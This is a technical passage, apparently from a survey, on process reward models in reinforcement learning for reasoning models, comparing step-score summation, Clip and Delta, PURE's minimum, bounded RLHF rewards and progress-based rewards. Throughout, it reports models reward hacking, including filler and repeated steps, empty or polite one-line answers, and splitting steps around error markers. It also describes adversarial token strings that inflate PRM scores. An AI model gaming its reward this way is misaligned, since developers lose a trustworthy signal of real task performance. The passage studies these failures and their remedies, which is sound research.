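Two common remedies also failed some of these tests. A penalty for each step still allowed large gains from meaningless or repeated steps. Dividing the total score by the number of steps gave the edited solution a higher return once the final sentence occurred often enough. Both results are expected, because an added step raises the total if it scores more than a constant penalty, and raises the average if it scores above the current average.

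The normalised step scores followed the method in *DeepSeekMath*. Accuracy held up for two epochs, fell sharply from the third, and ended at 12.36 per cent. Subtracting the mean gives below-average steps negative scores, so adding random filler no longer raises the return. But the model can still raise it by repeating the kinds of step that score above the mean, which may be why normalisation only delayed the collapse.

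### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections to the step scores. The first, Clip, replaces the score rₖ of step k with

min(rₖ − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. Every score above η becomes zero and every score below it becomes negative, so no step can add to the return. With η = 0.8, response A keeps its outcome reward of 5, and response B falls to 13 × (−0.1) = −1.3. In the editing tests, Clip gave lower and lower returns as the repetition grew.

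Clip puts an upper limit on the step total but no lower limit, so it can penalise long solutions too heavily. With η = 0.8, a correct response of 60 steps, each scored 0.7, has a step total of −6 and a return of −1 after adding 5 for the correct answer. An empty response has a return of 0. If the model can solve a hard problem only through many steps that the PRM is unsure of, giving up immediately is the better policy whenever those steps' total shortfall below η exceeds 5. Clip also doesn't discourage filler such as "Understand pattern", because steps scored above η receive no penalty.

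The second correction, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each score. For a response with K steps, step k earns

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ if k is less than K − 1,
- rₖ if k is K − 1,
- 0 if k is K.

If the scores of a four-step response are 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the steps earn 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. The sum is 0.9, the score of the first step. The sum equals the first score for any response with at least two steps, because each score between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, and the last score is never used. The return is therefore R + αr₁, and repeating a step in the middle adds nothing to it.

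The policy update doesn't use this total for every step. PPO gives each step its reward-to-go, and the sum from step k onwards is

(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + rₖ₋₁,

where the last term, for K − 1, is the score of the step before the final one.

With Delta, when the rewards are summed from step k onward, every score after rₖ cancels, so each step before the last receives R + αrₖ and the last step receives R. Except at the last step, this is the immediate credit described in the previous section. Delta limits the total to one step's score, but the update still rewards each step before the last for its own score.

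The two quantities differ because reward-to-go at step k leaves out the reward for step k − 1. Under Delta, that reward contains −rₖ, which would have cancelled step k's score. If every token received the full return instead, only the first step's score would remain.

The update under Delta also gives the model a small incentive to postpone its answer. Suppose the model is ready to finish and has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The final step then receives 2.5 on average. If the model first writes a filler step that scores 0.9 and leaves its chance of being right unchanged, the filler step receives 3.4. The editing tests could not reveal this incentive because they compared total returns, which under Delta contain only the first step's score.

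Applying Clip before Delta addresses the weaknesses of both. The clipped scores are never positive, so a filler step no longer receives more than the final answer. Delta then prevents the clipped scores from accumulating, so the correct 60-step response has a return of 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 instead of −1. This may explain why the combination had the highest greedy accuracy, but the accuracy differences are too small to confirm this.

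Compared with the outcome reward alone, greedy accuracy was 0.28 points lower with Clip, 0.10 higher with Delta and 0.86 higher with both. The outcome reward had added 5.68 points to the initial model's accuracy. When Gao and colleagues varied PPO's batch size with the outcome reward alone, greedy accuracy ranged from 29.00 to 30.66 per cent, a spread about twice the gain from using Clip and Delta together.

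The sampling results are more consistent. The combined correction raised sampling accuracy on MATH for each of six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, by 0.4 to 1.8 points (1.2 on average). Greedy accuracy rose for five of the six, with an average gain of 0.4 points across all six. The results don't include the spread across repeated runs, so even the sampling gains are uncertain. The corrections clearly prevented the collapse, but there is only modest evidence that step scores then improved on the outcome reward.

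### Later training runs

Later work has reproduced the collapse. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), training runs with summed scores failed almost from the start. The survey by Pan and colleagues lists forms of reward hacking other than padding: responses that reason without ever solving the problem, responses with too few or very short steps, and correct answers reached through wrong intermediate steps.

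Wang and colleagues trained grid-world agents with reward functions written by language models. They call it "reward flooding" when bonuses accumulate without the agent completing its task. Their software issues a warning when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time. They treat the warning as a rule of thumb because it also produces false alarms. Developers training language models can do a similar check by plotting the step total and the outcome reward separately.

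*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes such a divergence in a model trained to critique other models' responses. The process reward measured how closely its critiques matched human reviewers' critiques. When the measure counted only how many of the human reviewers' points the model had covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised unmatched points worked at first, but later in training the model began repeating identical critiques. This made its responses extremely long and raised the process reward while the outcome reward fell. The remedy was to instruct the judge to check for repetition before comparing the critiques.

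Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found the same divergence without summing the scores. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools, using 716 training tasks and 50 updates. A language model scored every turn, and the training software compared each score with those at the same turn in other attempts at the task. It then multiplied the result by 0.5 and added it, at that turn only, to the GRPO advantage from the outcome reward.

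The process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. On 81 tasks from films outside the training set, the model trained with the process reward scored 0.334 on average, compared with 0.413 for the outcome-only model and 0.284 for the untrained model. It made about three times as many tool calls as the outcome-only model. It ran out of budget before finishing in 44.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent for the outcome-only model.

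Immediate credit doesn't add later scores to earlier turns, so accumulation can't explain this failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the step scores encouraged useful habits, such as inspecting more frames and reasoning at greater length, which the model then overused until it ran out of turns. A judge that scores each turn on its own can give such a turn a high score. Only the outcome reward reflects that the turn leaves one fewer for finishing the task.

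The same step scores helped when their weight fell to zero partway through training. Zhao and colleagues kept the weight at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten, and used only the outcome reward for the last 20. The average score rose to 0.447, and the share of unfinished attempts fell to 6.2 per cent. Almost all of the advantage over outcome-only training came from the longest type of task, which involves adding sound and transitions to a rough edit. The score on these tasks was 0.293, compared with 0.201 for outcome-only training and 0.239 with the fixed weight. On the three shorter types, the average was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training.

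Once the weight reaches zero, the objective has the same optimum as the outcome reward, so the early step scores can affect the final model only through the policy they have already produced. Decaying the weight therefore allows training to use an additive signal without keeping its effect on the optimum. The weight needs to reach zero before the model learns to exploit the scores, and Zhao and colleagues chose their schedule after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong. They evaluated each trained model four times, which doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

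## Scoring a response by its worst step

Reducing the weight of the step scores limits how long they can mislead training. Cheng and colleagues, whose runs with summed scores failed almost at once, instead changed how the scores combine. In their method, PURE (short for process-supervised reinforcement learning), the process return is the lowest step score in the response. Padding can't raise it, because adding steps never raises the minimum. With the outcome reward added, response A has a total of 5 + 0.9 = 5.9 and response B has 0 + 0.7 = 0.7. A hundred more steps of the same quality would leave B at 0.7.

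The idea comes from how PRMs are used outside training. Developers who use a PRM to pick the best of several finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues argue that training should maximise the expected value of that score, min(r₁, …, rₙ).

### From scores to credit

PURE multiplies each step score by a weight:

rᵢ* = wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

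where T is a positive number called the temperature. The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. If one step scores d below another, its weight is exp(d/T) times as large. As T falls to zero this factor grows without limit, so the worst step ends up with a weight of 1 and every other step with 0. The rest of the training code stays as it was, and each step receives the reward-to-go of the transformed scores. In the limit, every step up to and including the worst one therefore receives the minimum score, and every later step receives zero.

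Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a wrong nine-step solution from one of their runs. The first three steps are about how to approach the problem, and the other six carry out the calculation. Their PRM, which can give negative scores, gave them to four of the calculation steps. The table shows the credit for each step before subtracting any baseline. The last two columns use the same scores and formula with lower temperatures.

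| Step | PRM score | Summed scores | PURE, T = 1 | PURE, T = 0.1 | PURE, T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
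| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0 |

Summation makes the three opening steps more likely and the calculation less likely, even though the whole solution is wrong. PURE makes all nine steps less likely. At T = 1, the largest reduction falls on step 5, the first wrong step, as Cheng and colleagues point out. But their experiments used T = 0.1, where the reduction is almost equal across the first five steps. At that setting, PURE treats most of a wrong solution much as an outcome reward would.

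Giving zero to the steps after the worst one introduces an error. PURE's transformed scores fail the condition for using reward-to-go, because the sum in the denominator includes steps that the model has not yet written. Suppose the worst score so far is 0.5 and one step remains. If that step scores 0.4, it becomes the new minimum and receives 0.4 as T approaches 0. If it scores 0.9, the earlier step remains the worst and the last step receives 0. The update therefore favours the worse step, although that step lowers the return from 0.5 to 0.4. At T = 0.1 the two credits are 0.29 and 0.02, so the worse step still receives more. The error does not occur when the new minimum is below zero. A last step that scores −0.7 receives −0.7, which is less than the 0 that a better step would receive. The error thus affects only choices among steps that the PRM scores as sound. Giving every token the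 full transformed return would remove it.

### Training on the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It reached an average F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first error in a solution. The previous best was 56.5. The F1 score accounts for both missed errors and false alarms.

They then trained three base models on about 8,000 problems from MATH, training each model with three different rewards. The first used only verified answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The second used only PURE's transformed scores. The third used the transformed scores on every problem, plus verified answers on a random tenth of the problems. The baseline for each response came from the seven other responses to the same prompt. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five mathematics benchmarks.

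| Base model | Untrained | Verified answers only | Minimum only | Minimum + a tenth verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, with or without verified answers, and by step 80 the benchmark average had fallen to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Taking the minimum instead of the sum made the PRM usable. The versions with step scores needed about 30 per cent as many training steps as the verified-answer version to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

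The most quoted result, 53.3 against 48.3, is weaker than it looks because about nine tenths of the lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combined version scored 82.5 and the verified-answer version 60.0. AMC23 scores mostly differ by multiples of 2.5 points, as they would on a 40-problem test, so the gap is about nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combined version leads by an average of 0.6 points. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence for the combination, because its 3.8-point lead there is spread over four of the five benchmarks, at 4 to 5 points each.

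All these figures come from the best checkpoint, a checkpoint being a copy of the model saved every 50 steps. If Cheng and colleagues chose it by the same benchmarks, that choice somewhat inflates every trained score. The figures also omit what happened later in training. With the minimum alone, reward hacking began at step 270, and the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Reward hacking occurred in every experiment without verified answers. A developer with no verified answers even for testing would have had difficulty telling which checkpoint to keep.

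Cheng and colleagues also compared temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B and report an average of 45.6 at T = 0.1 and 42.8 at both 0.01 and 1. The comparison is labeled as using the combined version, but its five benchmark scores at T = 0.1 are identical to those in the main results for the version without verified answers, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

### Three ways of failing

Cheng and colleagues sort the reward hacking they saw into three kinds, each with a different cause.

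In the first case, the model reasons about the problem but never solves it. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps proposing identities to apply, then stopped without substituting any numbers. Summing credit across steps causes this, as steps 1 to 3 in the example show. Planning steps score highly and carry little risk of error, so they earn more than the calculation.

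In the second failure, the model writes its whole response as one very long step. This appeared when Cheng and colleagues subtracted from each step's reward a baseline equal to the average process reward per step in the other responses. The more steps a response has, the more times the baseline is subtracted. If the baseline is 0.1 and the transformed scores add up to 0.8, a four-step response gets 0.4 and a one-step response gets 0.7. The model learned to avoid the blank lines that the software used as step boundaries. A baseline that does not depend on the number of steps removed the incentive.

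In the third failure, the model replies "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or writes nothing. Every run that used only the minimum eventually failed this way. The PRM scores each step using only that step and the text before it, so the score can't reflect that the response is about to end. A polite phrase contains no mistake when judged as the opening of a solution. Using the minimum strengthens the incentive to stop early, because further steps can lower the return but never raise it. Using verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure in the reported runs.

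They did not prevent every collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in the combined version, training on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365. Long, highly repetitive responses with correct final answers had first appeared four steps earlier. The answer check rewarded them, the PRM did not penalise them, and the model learned to repeat itself within five updates. Giving such responses a reward of zero helped little, because the model switched to near-synonyms, which the repetition measure could not detect.

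### What a bound guarantees

The minimum has the same range as a single step score, however long the response is. This gives a guarantee that is weaker than policy invariance but still useful. For one prompt, let g be the difference in outcome reward between a correct and a wrong answer, and let D be the width of the range in which the weighted process term αS must lie. For any correct response c and wrong response w,

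[R(c) + αS(c)] − [R(w) + αS(w)] ≥ g − D.

If D is smaller than g, every correct response outranks every wrong one. Using the minimum instead of the sum removes the need to limit the number of steps, because D is then α times the range of a single score. With Gao and colleagues' reward of 5 for a correct answer and scores between 0 and 1, any α below 5 would be enough.

PURE's experiments did not meet this condition. A correct answer added 1 to the reward, but the step scores in the nine-step example alone span 1.69, from −0.70 to 0.99. A wrong response whose worst step scores 0.9 would receive a total reward of 0.9, more than the 0.7 for a correct response whose worst step scores −0.3.

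Even when the condition holds, the process term changes the ranking among correct responses. Cheng and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of 0.001. With that weight and α = 1, a difference of 0.1 in the minimum would multiply the relative odds of two correct responses by e^100 at the optimum, so the PRM would in practice determine which correct solution the model writes.

The guarantee also has limited relevance to a model that often can't find a correct answer, because such a model chooses between ways of responding, each with some chance of success. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1, scores lie between 0 and 1, and α = 0.4, so every correct response outranks every wrong one. On a hard problem, a serious attempt that succeeds 20 per cent of the time and has an average minimum score of 0.3 has an expected return of 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.32. An empty phrase that scores 0.99 is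 never correct but returns 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396. If serious attempts have the same average minimum score on other problems, the empty phrase has the higher expected return whenever the chance of success is below about 28 per cent.

If a change of policy lowers accuracy from p′ to p but raises the combined return, the loss in average outcome reward, g(p′ − p), must be smaller than the gain in the average process term, which can't exceed D. The loss of accuracy is therefore less than D/g. When D is only just below g, this bound allows almost any loss of accuracy. A developer who wants to risk no more than 2 percentage points has to keep D below 2 per cent of g, which leaves the step scores little influence except where the outcome rewards are equal.

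Experiments with another capped reward show that reward hacking can continue below the cap. *Save the Good Prefix* gives a correct response a reward of 1 and a wrong one at most 0.5, for the text before its first error. When the method rewarded all of that text, the model exploited the step markers by splitting large faulty steps into small ones, which moved much of the content before the first detected error. The cap limited the return but not the number of tokens before the error, all of which received positive credit. *Save the Good Prefix* fixed this by withholding reward from the last stretch of text before the error, equal in length to the prompt.

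With this correction, the method beat GRPO on all three Qwen3 models in the study, by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average over eight benchmarks. It uses the PRM only to locate the first error, which it takes to be the first step scoring below 0.8. A comparison method that mixed the average step score with the outcome reward did worse than GRPO on all three models, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Its process term was also bounded, so bounding the scores was evidently not enough to make them a good target.

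### Testing the scorers under pressure

PURE's third failure depended on what its PRM did not detect. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied how easily other PRMs can be exploited, using two sizes of Skywork's PRM and one PRM from Qwen. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success at each step, so they used its last score as the reward. Qwen's is trained to locate the first error, so they used its minimum score. They applied three tests, each with more optimisation pressure than the one before.

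In the first test, Tiwari and colleagues edited existing solutions and measured how the scores changed. Style had little effect on either PRM, as rewording a solution or changing its length changed the average score by at most 0.04. Changes to the logic gave uneven results. When the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, the score fell by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered it by 0.78 and 0.15. Removing the question lowered it by only 0.07 and 0.20, which suggests that much of the score depends on how the solution reads by itself. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as better than Qwen at detecting a solution to a different question, but their summary statistics show a smaller average drop for Skywork (0.20) than for Qwen (0.32).

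The second test searched for strings of tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution. For the smaller Skywork model, adding a 100-token string raised the average score on eight flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised the score on eight solutions to problems not used in the search from 0.31 to 0.92. The attack was much less effective on the larger Skywork model and failed on Qwen's. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to using the minimum step score, because raising one step's score does not help if another's falls. The comparison is not quite even, since they placed the tokens before the solution for Qwen and after it for Skywork.

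In the third test they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by GRPO, with the PRM's score as the only reward. The prompts came from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Qwen's PRM had withstood the search for adversarial tokens, but it failed completely in ordinary training. This is essentially the same as the third failure in PURE, with a different PRM and a different training algorithm.

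Tiwari and colleagues then estimated how much of the gain with Skywork came from style. On new problems, the untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained model's scored 0.641. When another language model reworded the trained model's solutions without changing their mathematics, the score fell to 0.472. The drop of 0.169 is 43 per cent of the 0.395 gain, though this figure applies to one PRM and one small policy. The other 57 per cent remained after rewording, but the mathematics can't have improved much, because accuracy hardly changed. They describe the trained model's output as "elaborate but flawed reasoning", which better explains this part of the gain.

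In this test, the policy could solve almost none of the problems and there was no outcome reward to discourage exploiting the PRM, so doing so was nearly the only way to improve. This is an extreme case of the model of limited accuracy described above. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace such failures to outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data. PRMs are trained on attempted solutions, so a response containing only a polite sentence is unlike the data they learned from.

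### Bounded rewards in training on human preferences

The case for bounding a learned reward also has support from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model trained on human preferences scores the whole response. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use "reward shaping" for any transformation of that score, a wider meaning than an extra reward added to it. They recommend that the transformed reward should be bounded, and that it should grow quickly at first and then level off. Their own version is

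r_RL = σ(r − r_ref), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where r is the reward model's score for the response and r_ref its score for a reference response to the same prompt. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the new response to the reference. A response that improves from 0 to 2 points above the reference gains 0.38. An improvement from 4 to 6 points gains less than 0.02, so the optimiser has little reason to chase very high scores, which are the least trustworthy.

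This transformation keeps the order of the responses to a prompt because σ is an increasing function, whereas PURE's minimum can rank two responses differently from their sums. But even σ can change which policy is best when the model must choose between a safe response and a gamble on a very high score, because it makes that score worth less.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO. After one pass through the data, the model trained on the raw score won 0.1 per cent of comparisons with its starting point, in a test that corrects for length, while the model trained on the bounded reward won 70.8 per cent. At each run's best checkpoint, the win rates were close, at 70.5 per cent for the raw score and 69.4 per cent for the bounded reward. Bounding kept the model near its peak for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop, but it did not raise the peak.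 PURE's runs show a similar delay, from step 25 to step 270. Reporting only the best checkpoints would have hidden the large gap between Fu and colleagues' two models after one pass.

The form of the bound matters. One alternative clipped each score to within one standard deviation of the running average, and that model won none of its comparisons after one pass, probably because the limits rise with the scores and so the reward has no fixed ceiling. Fu and colleagues also attribute much of the benefit to the critic, which learns more easily from rewards that vary less. Their theorem bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite when γ is 1, the usual setting for language models. For a single final reward between 0 and 1, the theorem is unnecessary because the variance can't exceed 0.25. With GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking even with the raw score,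 and bounding improved the results only slightly. Their evidence therefore applies only partly to reasoning models trained without a critic.

### What developers report

DeepSeek tried a PRM while developing its reasoning model R1 and abandoned it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the PRM among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Whether an intermediate step is correct is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. A learned PRM also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes further resources. The paper adds that these failures do not prove PRMs incapable of producing good reasoning models.

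Later evidence supports each reason to a different degree. Step boundaries do cause problems, as the giant steps in PURE and the split steps in *Save the Good Prefix* show, but both papers found workable remedies. Labelling is less of an obstacle in mathematics, where PRM800K already exists, than in fields without such data. Reward hacking occurred in every run in which Cheng and colleagues or Tiwari and colleagues used a PRM alone, which is consistent with "inevitably". But that word is too strong for PURE's combined version, which remained stable at its standard weight with verified answers on only a tenth of the problems.

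*Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) goes further than DeepSeek, reporting that R1 and QwQ-32B, another model trained by reinforcement learning, judged the steps of mathematical solutions better than models trained specifically as PRMs. If training on answers already teaches a model to recognise bad steps, a separate PRM has less to add. But this result does not show that step rewards are useless in training, because recognising a bad step when asked is different from receiving credit for avoiding one.

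DeepSeek instead relied on fixed rules and on language models that compare an answer with a known solution, and it found both robust against reward hacking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related arrangement for a model that repairs software. A submitted change earns a reward only if it passes tests in a separate environment. A second model then examines the changes that pass, and any that it classifies as successful reward hacking receive zero. This learned judge scores only the finished submission and can only take a reward away. Its errors can remove the reward from a legitimate solution, but unlike a badly weighted step score, they can't lift a failing solution above a passing one that keeps its reward. One report isn't enough to establish how common this practice is, and other developers may use step scores in ways they have not described.

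## Rewarding progress between steps

Taking the minimum of the step scores stops padding from raising the return, but a step can still score well by looking correct, even if it only restates the problem. An alternative is to reward each step for its progress, defined as the probability of a correct final answer after the step minus the probability before it.

Suppose the probability of success is 0.4 at the prompt, 0.7 after the first step, still 0.7 after a second step that repeats the first, and 1 after a third step that gives the correct answer. Progress rewards for the three steps are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, for a total of 0.6. If the reward for each step were the probability itself, the steps would receive 0.7, 0.7 and 1, and the model could gain another 0.7 each time it repeated the first step, instead of nothing.

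### What progress adds up to

A probability of success depends on who finishes the solution. Let μ be the model that does so, and let V^μ(s) be its chance of reaching the right answer from the text s. The progress of step k is

Pₖ = V^μ(sₖ₊₁) − V^μ(sₖ).

A finished response leaves nothing to complete, so its value is simply its outcome reward R(y), which is 1 or 0. The intermediate values cancel, and the total for a response y to a prompt x is

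Σₖ Pₖ = R(y) − V^μ(x).

The wrong three-step solution that illustrated λ = 0 also starts at 0.4. Its steps earn 0.3, −0.6 and −0.1, which add up to −0.4. The correct solution's total is higher by 1, the same gap as under the outcome reward.

If μ is fixed, V^μ(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. Progress rewards used alone therefore have the same optimal policy as the outcome reward, with or without a KL penalty. Adding them to the outcome reward with weight α gives a return of (1 + α)R(y) − αV^μ(x). This leaves the ranking of policies for that prompt unchanged, but it reduces the effective KL coefficient from β to β/(1 + α).

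The shaping theorem's terminal condition fails here because the final potential is R(y), which varies between responses, so the theorem doesn't guarantee invariance. But the amount left over is the outcome reward itself, so it can't favour a wrong answer.

### Where the cancellation fails

Real systems estimate V^μ, and the effect of a wrong estimate depends on where it is used. If the same estimate for a prefix is used as both its arrival value and its departure value, errors in the middle of a response cancel. For example, estimates of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, followed by a verified 1, give rewards of 0.5, −0.7 and 0.8. These sum to 0.6, which depends only on the first and last values. Errors in the middle estimates make the updates noisier but don't change the optimum.

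Errors accumulate if a model predicts the progress of each step directly. An overestimate of 0.05 per step adds 1.5 over thirty steps, which is more than the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. Padding then once again increases the total reward, since each filler step receives 0.05 for progress it didn't make.

A verifier has to score the finished response. If the estimator scores it instead, the total becomes V̂(y) − V̂(x). On a prompt with a value of 0.4, a polished wrong solution estimated at 0.95 then earns 0.55, while exact progress would give −0.4. As with PURE's minimum, the range of this total doesn't grow with the number of steps, so adding an outcome reward of 1 for correct responses still ranks them all above the incorrect ones if α is below 1 and all estimates lie between 0 and 1.

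An update that credits each step only with its own progress fails to preserve the optimum, even when the values are exact. Suppose μ is not the model in training, and that from some point in a solution μ succeeds half the time. After an unusual step, the trained model has a 90 per cent chance of success and μ has 30 per cent. After a routine step, the chances are 80 and 70 per cent. With α = 1, immediate credit is 0.9 + (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.7 for the unusual step and 0.8 + (0.7 − 0.5) = 1.0 for the routine one, so the update favours the routine step, which is the worse choice for the trained model.

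Cumulative credit corrects this because the trained model's later progress makes up for μ's low estimate. After the unusual step, further progress averages 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which raises its credit to 1.3. The routine step gains only another 0.1 and ends at 1.1. In general, the progress from step k onwards adds up to R − V^μ(sₖ), where V^μ(sₖ) is a baseline. With exact progress and cumulative credit, the average update is therefore 1 + α times that of the outcome reward, and the choice of μ affects only the noise.

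### Measuring progress with another model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rewarding Progress* that μ should be a separate model, called the prover policy. They point out that a model's own progress adds nothing to the average direction of its update, since a policy gradient method already computes advantages. A weak model also makes almost no measurable progress on hard problems, because its chance of success stays near zero no matter what it writes.

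Their update for a step aₕ taken from the text sₕ is

∇ log π(aₕ | sₕ) · [Q^π(sₕ, aₕ) + αA^μ(sₕ, aₕ)],

summed over the steps. Q^π is the trained model's chance of success after the step, and A^μ is the prover's change in that chance. The prover's later progress is missing. This follows from their objective, which draws the text before each step from the previous version of the policy and only the step itself from the current one. The gradient then ignores how a step changes the texts that the model will reach later.

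The method therefore uses immediate credit and is not policy-invariant, which is also why the prover matters. Under cumulative credit, an exact prover would not affect the average update, so any benefit beyond lower noise must come from leaving out later progress.

#### Why a weaker prover can help

A strong prover can solve a problem from almost any prefix, so its chance of success barely changes after either a useless restatement or a useful idea, and A^μ is near zero for both. A weaker prover may succeed only after the useful idea, but one that is too weak fails with or without it.

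Setlur and colleagues make this precise for an idealised case with exact values, a separate set of action probabilities in each state, and a small learning rate. Their lower bound on the improvement from one update grows with the variance of A^μ across the steps the policy might take, and shrinks when A^μ and the policy's own advantages disagree strongly. In the example of the unusual step, the two favour opposite choices.

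One convenient family of provers samples K solutions from the trained model and keeps the best. If the model succeeds with probability q from some prefix, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose the model has a 2 per cent chance of success after one step and a 10 per cent chance after another. With K = 4, the prover's chances are about 8 and 34 per cent, which makes the steps easier to distinguish. With K = 32, model chances of 30 and 60 per cent both become more than 99.99 per cent, so the difference almost disappears.

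The first test of the idea used an artificial task in which a policy had to produce a response containing a hidden sequence of tokens. The vocabulary had 15 tokens, and the outcome reward was 1 only if the complete sequence appeared. Adding the prover's progress to this reward made learning about ten times as sample-efficient as using the outcome reward alone, but only provers of intermediate strength helped.

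#### Results in search and in training

For mathematics, Setlur and colleagues trained process advantage verifiers (PAVs), which estimate progress under a prover. They fitted a language model to soft labels from the prover's continuations and took the differences between its predictions for neighbouring prefixes.

In search, the policy stays fixed and the PAV helps choose among partial solutions. Beam search holds a limited number of them, samples three next steps from each, and keeps the best. If it ranks candidates only by their chance of success, a step that lowers the chance from 0.75 to 0.70 beats one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. Adding progress to the score keeps more of the improving solutions. The final choice among completed solutions uses only the estimated chance of success, so the progress bonus can't directly select a wrong answer.

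On MATH, with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, this search was more than 8 per cent more accurate than sampling complete solutions and picking the one with the highest outcome score. *Rewarding Progress* reports a saving in computation of 1.5 to 5 times in its summary, but 5 to 10 times in its results. The best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model was for itself.

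In reinforcement learning, the PAV rewards improved the 2-billion-parameter model by 11 per cent and the 9-billion-parameter model by 15 per cent over their starting points. In both cases, this was over 7 per cent more than outcome-only training achieved. The smaller model matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the iterations. A fixed 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, although they surpassed it within a few updates.

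Models trained with PAVs also produced more varied solutions. When Setlur and colleagues drew 64 or more solutions per problem, the model trained on outcomes alone was less likely to produce a correct one than the model before reinforcement learning. The PAV-trained model avoided this loss, and with search added, it solved more of the problems that the earlier model had failed in all 256 attempts. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to PAVs giving credit for useful steps in wrong solutions.

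These are strong results for a method without a guarantee, and they suggest that the provers seldom disagreed badly with the trained models. However, the sixfold saving is in training iterations, and generating the PAV's training data also took computation. Singh and colleagues, who sampled new continuations throughout training, found that the extra computation outweighed the gain.

### Advantages and Q-values

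Setlur and colleagues also trained a model using a strong prover's chance of success after each step as the reward, without subtracting its chance before the step. The model learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. A strong prover can succeed from almost any step, so every rephrasing earned nearly the maximum reward.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this difference between values and progress holds in general. For any fixed policy μ, a policy that maximises the summed advantages A^μ also maximises the original return. The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which states that the expected sum of A^μ along the responses of a policy π equals J(π) − J(μ), where J is the expected original return. J(μ) does not depend on π, so both objectives rank all policies identically. For text, the summed advantages cancel to R(y) − V^μ(x),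 and averaging this over responses gives the lemma.

They also proved that Q-values can fail. There is a decision problem and a μ for which the policy that maximises μ's summed Q-values has an original return at least 1/3 below the best possible. A small programming example shows how this can happen. The outcome reward is the fraction of tests passed. Design A can pass every test, but μ always spoils it in the second step. Design B passes 60 per cent of the tests whatever happens next, and μ always chooses it.

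| Design | Q-value, step 1 | Q-value, step 2 | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, completed well | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The Q-values score B higher because they count its expected outcome twice and A's only once, even though A passes 40 per cent more of the tests. Length is not the cause, since both designs take two steps. The advantages score A higher by exactly 0.4.

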